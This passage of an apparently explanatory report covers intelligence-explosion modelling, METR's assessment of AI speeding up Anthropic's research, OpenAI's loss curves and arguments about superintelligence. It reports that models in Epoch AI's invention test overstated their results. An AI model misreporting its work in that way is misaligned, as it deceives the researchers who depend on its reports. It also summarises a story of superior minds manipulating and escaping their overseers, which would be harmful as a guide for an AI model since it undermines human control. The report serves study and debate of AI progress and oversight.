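That result assumes training runs have been getting shorter for some time before AI takes over the research. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which a training run still lasts 100 days but algorithms are already doubling in efficiency every month, about ten times today's pace. In his main example, capability reaches infinity after 5 months if improvements take effect immediately, and after 16 months if the AI needs retraining. With settings closer to his central estimate, these times become 8 and 27 months. Very optimistic settings reduce the time with retraining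 to 4.6 months, or 3.2 if the first training run lasts only 30 days.

Davidson concludes that a software explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs are much shorter by then, or AI can make large gains without retraining. Even his slower figures may be too fast, because the AI in his spreadsheet never has to restart its training from scratch.

Post-training is one way to improve an AI without a new pretraining run. Another is to run the same model with less computing power, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Developers could make and test some of these changes within a day. Forethought cites an estimate that selected post-training techniques improved models as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. Such gains will eventually get harder to find, and the time needed to train a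 new model would then limit the speed of progress again.

### A simulation of the software loop

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all the research at an AI company. They assume the company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast as a human. They also assume that its number of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or to understand the results. They ran the simulation many times with random values for four inputs.

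| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of the runs, AI made more than three years of progress within one year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. In about 40%, it made three years of progress within four months, and in about 10% it made ten years of progress in that time. These percentages apply only if AI can already do all the research, so they are not forecasts of whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

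A "year of progress" here means progress from better software and more compute together. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has recently contributed half, so with a fixed stock of chips, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. At the middle speed-up of eight times, those six years take nine months, even if the pace never rises again. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on the immediate jump in speed when the AI researchers start work. Ten years of overall progress would take two and a half years at the same pace, so fitting it into one year requires a larger initial jump or strong acceleration afterwards.

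Effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain, and six years is a millionfold gain. To show what a millionfold gain might mean, Davidson and Houlden start with 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed. They end with 30 million, each thinking at 120 times human speed. Total thinking time rises from the equivalent of 900,000 human researchers to 3.6 billion. Each AI would also surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a typical one. The conversion from effective compute comes from a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

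Davidson and Houlden admit that their results depend heavily on guesswork, and they say "garbage in, garbage out" of their own model. For example, they started their estimate of r at 1.4, based on image recognition. They doubled it because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and raised it to about 4 to include post-training. They then cut it to 3 because compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines to design for, and to 1.2 because AI will have used up some of the easier improvements by 2030. Without the doubling for capability, r would be below 0.9 even before the last cut, and progress would slow down after the initial jump.

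The size of that initial jump is also uncertain. The estimate comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the total speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times. Less capable AI may also have made many of the easy improvements before full automation arrives, leaving fewer for the explosion itself. When Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which AI takes over gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. But they also used more optimistic values for r and for the room left to improve, reasoning that this version starts earlier.

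Even with the right inputs, the length of a takeoff would depend partly on luck. Li and colleagues modelled progress as separate discoveries that arrive at random times. They again used Chan and colleagues' central estimates, but this time left out any delay. If each discovery improves software by 1%, capability reaches infinity after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each one doubles software efficiency, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. With tenfold discoveries, it is 6.9 to 57 months, with about a 20% chance of taking less than a year. Both very short and very long takeoffs become more likely if progress depends on a few large breakthroughs.

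### Where improvement would stop

A fast takeoff produces superintelligence only if AI can improve far enough before it reaches a ceiling. Neural networks may have a ceiling of their own, since even the best possible network might fall well short of the best possible AI on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software as a whole could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10^28 to train. Matching the brain's efficiency would then be a ten-thousandfold improvement. They think AI could go well beyond that, partly because a brain receives very little data for its size and much of what it learns has nothing to do with AI research.

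These gains would be much larger than any on record. The biggest that Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency over three years. They also mention that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain. If those two are right, AI would advance by about a year's worth of progress at the recent pace and then slow down.

Better chips would raise the limit on how far AI could improve. Forethought estimates that current chip technology could improve about a hundredfold, and that new technology could raise the total improvement to a millionfold. At that point chips would approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information in an ordinary computer. Making more chips could multiply computing power by another 100,000 or so without using energy from space. But none of this would help a takeoff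 that stalled after a few months, because the new chips would not exist yet.

Training data could be a tighter limit. Developers now improve their data by filtering out poor material and paying experts to demonstrate their work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that AI that is better than the experts will have to produce its own examples, which takes considerable compute. AI can also use today's methods partly because people have written millions of web posts and programs about them. No such writing will exist for a method that AI has just invented, so the next model may be worse at using it than at using the old method.

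Forethought argues that these problems would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. If every step takes 50% longer, a ten-month takeoff would become a 15-month one, but each step can still be shorter than the one before. This holds only if the added time stays proportional to the length of each step. If each improvement in data takes relatively more work than the last, the steps could start getting longer.

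Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner could not predict every chaotic system or win a game from a hopeless position, and it would still need experiments to learn about the world. An intelligence explosion might also stall long before it reached those limits because of some weakness in the AI that started it, so two explosions could end at very different levels of ability.

Some limits on AI progress may be temporary. In Burtsev's model, self-amplifying progress ends as the current approach to AI runs out of improvements, but a major discovery can make more improvements possible. Forethought describes a similar "bumpy" scenario, in which software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down. Progress later resumes, gradually at first, as chips become better and more plentiful. In Forethought's fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting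 AI finds ways to make chips and build factories much faster, so progress doesn't noticeably pause.

### What a takeoff of days would need

If effective compute doubled every day, it would grow a thousandfold in ten days, a gain that takes three years at recent rates. Forethought treats daily doubling, about 100 times the recent pace, as a theoretical limit that AI might conceivably reach. Davidson and Houlden don't expect progress to average even 30 times the recent pace over a year without a radically new approach to AI.

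For a takeoff to last days, pretraining would have to become far quicker, or the AI would have to improve without it. Cutting a 100-day training run to one day on the same chips takes a hundredfold gain in efficiency, or nearly seven doublings, and all of it would go into speed without making the AI any smarter. Skipping pretraining would work only if the first human-level AI had so much unused potential that post-training and better scaffolding could make it superintelligent. A technique as useful as 30 times more compute supplies about five of the ten doublings in a thousandfold gain. To gain that much, the AI would have to find at least two techniques that good, and they would have to keep their full benefits when combined.

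For a takeoff to last only days, the AI would also have to test each change within hours. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 survey of recursive self-improvement, lists the rising cost of validation, diminishing returns and scarce compute among the things that could hold back later rounds of improvement. If people spent even a week checking each new version, a takeoff of days would be impossible unless a single version made the whole jump.

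A takeoff could take only months even if training runs still last three months, as they do today. If each run brought a tenfold gain, as much as a recent year of progress, three in a row would produce a thousandfold gain in nine months. That is four times the recent overall pace, or eight times the recent pace of software progress. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is that software will progress eight times as fast as it has recently when AI takes over the research. They expect the resulting AI to be well beyond human ability in many broad fields, though perhaps still short of superintelligence.

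## How close to self-sustaining acceleration was AI research in late 2026?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins with AI that can do all the research at an AI company, whereas in late 2026 people still did the most important parts. But AI was helping enough to affect the pace of progress, and in November two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, let outsiders see some of the evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

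From August to October 2026, METR, the evaluator whose task tests Tadepalli used, had a team at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. Over eleven weeks, it held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

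METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

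When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The result depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone would fit a simpler explanation, in which Anthropic made one big jump with a model called Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models don't fit that explanation. They also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9 times, from the roughly 1.7 Anthropic had published with an earlier model. Ryan Greenblatt, whose conversion from computing power to ability Davidson and Houlden used, had expected a speed-up of only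 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot verify that finding. METR also disclosed that one member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

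Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold in the company's safety policy.

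### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI has since become the main one. Its reasons for this view are redacted.

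Another possible explanation for Anthropic's speed-up is that the company benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. In a long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI was introducing reasoning models. It had trained these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, so each company sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody had credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused it.

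Research by Epoch AI, which created the public index, supports the first half of this argument. Three of its four measures of capability accelerated around when reasoning models appeared. The fourth, from a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, rose in a straight line throughout. A new training method can evidently double the pace of benchmark progress without much help from AI.

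The two explanations are compatible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research, though it would not publish the details. AI could still have contributed a lot to the steeper slope that followed.

More time would help to show whether the speed-up came from a new training method or from AI's help with research. If it came from a training method, progress should continue at the new pace or slow down as the method's easy gains run out. If it came from AI, and better AI helps more, the pace should keep rising. One year of scores on benchmarks that Anthropic's models have nearly maxed out is too little evidence to tell which.

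### How much faster were the researchers?

For a company's models to improve twice as fast, its researchers must work much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Part of AI progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI researchers have not accelerated. If software and compute used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

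Better software takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that quadrupling labour doubles the pace of software progress. A pace two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that after several months the necessary increase would be about tenfold. That is like each researcher doing ten days of work every day. Hiring ten times as many people would probably achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.

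Anthropic's staff have informally reported a twelvefold boost, which is close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey at Anthropic and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on how much overall progress sped up. If overall progress were 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, and software and compute had contributed equally, software progress would be 1.8 times as fast. Labour would then have to rise about threefold instead of ninefold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

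Even on Cotra's figures, software progress was two to three times as fast as before, well short of the eightfold speed-up that is the middle estimate for when AI takes over all the research. At double the overall pace, three years of progress would still take a year and a half, which is far from a hard takeoff. Cotra worries that the speed-up could compound. A simple extrapolation in which better AI keeps accelerating research reaches superintelligence within a year.

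### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Pachocki argues that better prediction is the main source of new abilities, and that the pace of this improvement is therefore the best guide to where AI is going.

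Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Given the words "I really like", the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next, say "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities across every token in a body of text, and lower is better. A loss of 0.7 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%.

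OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one. Different ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten.

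Part of the contrast comes from how little prediction had improved earlier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 predicted the test code hardly any better than GPT-4 had almost three years before. OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Loss began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3.

That pattern also fits an explanation that doesn't involve AI systems doing research. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had many chips that earlier training runs had not fully used, so it could make several bigger runs in quick succession. The results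 of two years of ordinary human work and underused compute would then have appeared in the record within a few months.

This explains the start of the acceleration better than AI-driven research does, because any AI that helped design Spud was a model from 2025 or earlier, when agents were much weaker. But a backlog can run out, so if loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027 without an equally large rise in compute, gw's explanation will look much less convincing.

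The record may also contain errors. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one splits the same code into fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict and the later model looks worse than it is, which could have hidden some of the early progress.

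### Why loss and benchmarks disagree

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a change of trend in early 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a note that METR published on 5 December. If pretraining had suddenly improved about seven times as fast, benchmark scores might have been expected to jump as well.

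The note proposes that models differ in two ways: how well they predict text, and how well they use extra output. A model that uses extra output well can solve harder problems by writing out more steps, even if it predicts the next token no better than its predecessor. Benchmarks usually let models write out these steps, but loss measurements don't. OpenAI may have mainly improved its models' use of output before 2026 and mainly their prediction since then. That would have kept its benchmark scores rising steadily while its loss first stalled and then fell sharply. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

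Evidence from Anthropic fits the hypothesis. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), released the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised its models' benchmark scores while barely changing their loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

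The measured speed of an intelligence explosion therefore depends on the metric. OpenAI's progress accelerated about sevenfold in early 2026 when measured by loss, but the capability indices showed no change in pace at that point, so the sevenfold figure does not show that AI progress as a whole became seven times faster. Raschka similarly notes that loss measures prediction rather than the number of tasks a model can solve, though he finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks perceived performance.

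### Was the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if AI would keep speeding up progress with human labour and training compute held fixed. Anthropic could double its pace with AI's help and still fall short of this standard if further gains depended on hiring more people and buying more chips each year. Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that AI research did not yet meet the standard.

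Their test is a more general form of the condition in the growth equation. Better algorithms can make the next discovery easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable models, which help with the search. Growth accelerates without extra people or chips if these two effects together raise the rate of discovery by more than 1% for each 1% improvement in algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues express this condition in terms of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself if each point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents is about 9% per point. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point compounds to a fourfold increase in productivity, and a 9% gain to about 2.4-fold.

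On these figures, the loop had about three-fifths of the strength it needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The authors call the calculation rough. They derived the 9% from reports of how much AI helps engineers, the kind of evidence METR has criticised. They also think the effect has been increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Even that might be short-lived, since the loop could weaken again as people, experiments or data became bottlenecks.

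The technologist Ramez Naam sees a much wider gap. In *Where's the intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), he argued that the loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. The disagreement greatly affects how soon self-sustaining acceleration could begin. A few generations of better models might increase AI's effect on research by the two-thirds that Cunningham and colleagues' estimate requires, but if Naam is right, even quadrupling that effect would not be enough.

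METR's finding does not settle this, because Anthropic's compute kept growing during the year METR studied. Better data could settle it. Cunningham and colleagues most want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not describe them publicly.

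### What AI could and could not do in research

Tests on individual research tasks suggest that the loop was held back partly by models' weak judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

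The difference arises partly because reinforcement learning works best with answers that a computer can check. Nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice, since the results may take months and depend on many other things.

OpenAI's internal results were also uneven. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. These figures cover only tasks researchers chose to delegate, so some of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks to delegate.

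Inventing a new method is harder than carrying out a known one. Epoch AI tested invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to devise a training method as good as one people had recently invented, which the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

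Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two questions that researchers had already answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results.

These tests are small, and some of the models tested were soon out of date. But their results are consistent with what METR learned at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers there told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon be able to do so.

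AI can speed up research a great deal without inventing anything, because so much of the work is engineering. In Tadepalli's model, however, the tasks that only people can do limit the total gain. If those tasks mostly require judgment, progress on longer coding tasks will not remove the limit. This is the main weakness of forecasts that extend recent trends. Mowshowitz quotes one by Benjamin Todd that depends on judgment improving as steadily as everything else. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

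### Slowing down on purpose

Developers could also decide not to let the loop run. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

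In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. Pachocki proposed that developers do this by agreeing on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promising not to go past each one until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone might be a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects further transformative abilities as OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

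A common limit on loss would require developers to measure loss the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and has an average loss of 0.70 per token. A model that predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 1,300 tokens would have an average loss of 0.54, so it would appear to have passed a limit set between those values when the first model had not. Developers could fix this by dividing each model's total loss on the same test text by the number of characters in the text.

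Kaplan's objection is harder to fix. He agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he wants to work on shared measures. But a limit on loss would not restrict reinforcement learning, which has produced large gains in ability with almost no change in loss. Post-training and scaffolding are also the quickest parts of the software loop, so a developer could stay within a limit on pretraining loss while its AI kept improving itself by the fastest routes.

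## Why might such a system outrun human science?

A developer that did let the loop run could use the resulting AI to study physics, chemistry or mathematics as well as AI itself. The argument that human science would then fall far behind has four premises:

1. Developers can make many copies of an AI researcher and run them faster than people think.
2. AI can also become a better thinker than any human.
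3. More and better research effort leads to more discoveries.
4. There is still a great deal to discover.

If all of these are true, a technology explosion is likely. Few people doubt that developers can copy software. Most of the disagreement is about how much cleverer than people AI could become, and how much extra thinking would achieve.

### Counting researchers

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought estimated that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year. Each year, developers had about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and they got about ten times as much work out of each unit of it. Falling prices are a sign of that rise in efficiency. A million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and less than three years later the same number from a better model cost about $0.04.

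MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort is growing 600 times as fast as human research effort, at 2,400% a year compared with 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since AI effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years. Even so, AI could quickly go from a minor contributor to the main one. If it did 1% as much research as people in one year, it would do 25% as much the next year and six times as much the year after.

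They don't assume that this pace lasts. In their conservative scenario, training compute stops growing and there is no software feedback loop, but AI effort still grows fivefold a year for the decade after it matches human effort, a total increase of about ten million times.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Their model, like Jones's, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work and for ideas getting harder to find. The figure is so high partly because the number of researchers, growing at 4% a year, would rise about fifty-fold over a century of ordinary progress. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Research effort grows far more than that even in their conservative scenario, so they think a century of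 progress in a decade is more likely than not. If the last hundred years of progress had taken ten, people would have first flown nonstop across the Pacific in late 1925 and walked on the moon in mid-1929.

The allowance for experiments is a guess, and the calculation also assumes that research effort can be added up. Tadepalli's objection about computer science students applies here too, because ten million mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would have.

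It is also unclear what a "century" of progress would contain. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could offset a lack of progress in medicine. But their list of the last century's advances includes penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear power and synthetic fertiliser. A decade with centuries' worth of new mathematics and no new drugs would be extraordinary, but would change daily life much less than the twentieth century did.

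### Better minds

In his 2014 book, Bostrom divided superintelligence into three kinds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer. Bostrom thought each kind could eventually build the others, but some problems might need a cleverer mind to solve directly.

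One chess game suggests that a single better mind can outperform a crowd. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves on an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky cites the game in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and suggests that people combine their thinking badly because speech is slow. The game also weakens the argument from numbers, because millions of human-level AI researchers would achieve less than their number suggests unless they shared ideas much better than people do.

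Yudkowsky's main evidence for the power of intelligence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two species share about 95% of their genetic material, and the human brain is about four times as large, yet only humans have built rockets. He expects a similar gap between humans and superintelligence, so people might not understand its solutions in advance. Similarly, someone who saw the plans for an air conditioner in 1517 would not have realised that it could cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure.

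The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows that a modest change in a brain can have enormous effects, but not that this can happen again. Humans may have crossed a threshold when they acquired language, which let each generation build on what the last one knew. If that was the decisive change, a cleverer mind might be better at science without being as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees.

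The AI researcher François Chollet puts even more weight on culture. In the essay that Yudkowsky was answering, he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a civilisation, and that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." On this view, most human problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would make little difference. Chollet pointed out that people with exceptional IQs don't have proportionally exceptional power, and don't solve most of the major problems.

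Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, so differences between people are weak evidence of what other designs could do. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Human players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger opponents, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days.

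The example is convincing for Go, where a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who won, but no such simulator exists for most of science. Chollet's argument from culture is also much weaker than it was in 2017, because language models start with much of civilisation's recorded knowledge, learned from human writing. They lack what people know but have never written down, such as how to get a delicate experiment to work.

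Chollet also argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. The theorem is true, but most of those possible problems have no pattern. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that has come up heads 150 times and tails 75 times. A simple rule based on past tosses gives about a two-thirds chance of heads on the next one. The rule would be useless in a world where the future had no connection to the past, but science doesn't have to work in such a world.

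### How much room there is above human ability

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on research on human experts. Experts learn to recognise what matters in a situation and to mentally simulate what would happen next. To develop these skills, they need prompt and clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess players get it. Clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts often do not, and experienced people in those fields may be little better than beginners.

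Prediction has limits that no amount of intelligence removes. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until a long-range weather forecast is useless, and more thinking cannot replace the missing measurements. But people can fall well short of what they could work out from the information they have, as most participants did in a forecasting tournament on world events. The best amateurs, known as superforecasters, had no special access to information, yet their predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' predictions 100 days ahead. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5, while the others scored 0.37.

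Sotala thinks such a system might outrun human science partly because people have limited working memory, the amount of information they can keep in mind at once. According to one study of experts, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. A computer model can include thousands of variables. The width of the birth canal and the energy that neurons consume also limit human brains. These limits have nothing to do with how useful intelligence is, so it would be a coincidence if its benefits ran out exactly there.

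The benefits of greater intellectual ability don't seem to stop within the human range. A long-running American study followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able young people. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 7.5% of the highest quarter later earned patents, compared with 3.8% of the lowest quarter. For tenure at a leading university, the figures were 3% and 0.4%.

This supports the claim that AI could be better at science than people, but it doesn't show how much better. Sotala looked for a firm lower limit on the time a takeoff would need and did not find one, so he found no reason to rule out a takeoff within days or weeks. That is a weak conclusion, because failing to find a limit does not show that such a fast takeoff is likely.

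### Learning from little data

A better scientist might also need fewer observations. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story, *That Alien Message* (2008), about a world in which the average person is as clever as the cleverest few per cent of people today. The stars begin to flicker, transmitting one bit of information a second. After six weeks, people have received about four million bits, which turn out to be a picture of another universe. The next picture comes ten years later. By the time the third arrives, scientists have worked out much of that universe's physics. They eventually learn to manipulate the beings who sent the pictures, and escape their control. For those beings, only three days have passed.

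The story is about speed as well as intelligence, since an AI that thought fast enough would have years to study each moment of its input. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that data limits what anyone can learn, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Even so, twenty well-chosen bits are enough to pick out one possibility from a million.

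The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The limit assumes that every bit carries new information, but the hundredth frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first twenty. The video also lacks the necessary evidence. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure this kind of attraction in a laboratory, the physicist Henry Cavendish needed 160 kg balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air. Evidence for general relativity came from tiny irregularities in Mercury's orbit and from starlight bending around the sun during an eclipse.

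titotal ends with a trick. The apple and grass in the article's pictures are computer-generated, and the software that made them contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. Any AI that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world it was looking at.

The two positions are closer than they appear. Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI would consider general relativity, and "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" at that, while titotal objects that the AI could not find out whether the theory was true. titotal also accepts that an AI with all the evidence people had would have discovered the laws of physics far faster than they did. A real AI would have that evidence from the start, along with every other published measurement.

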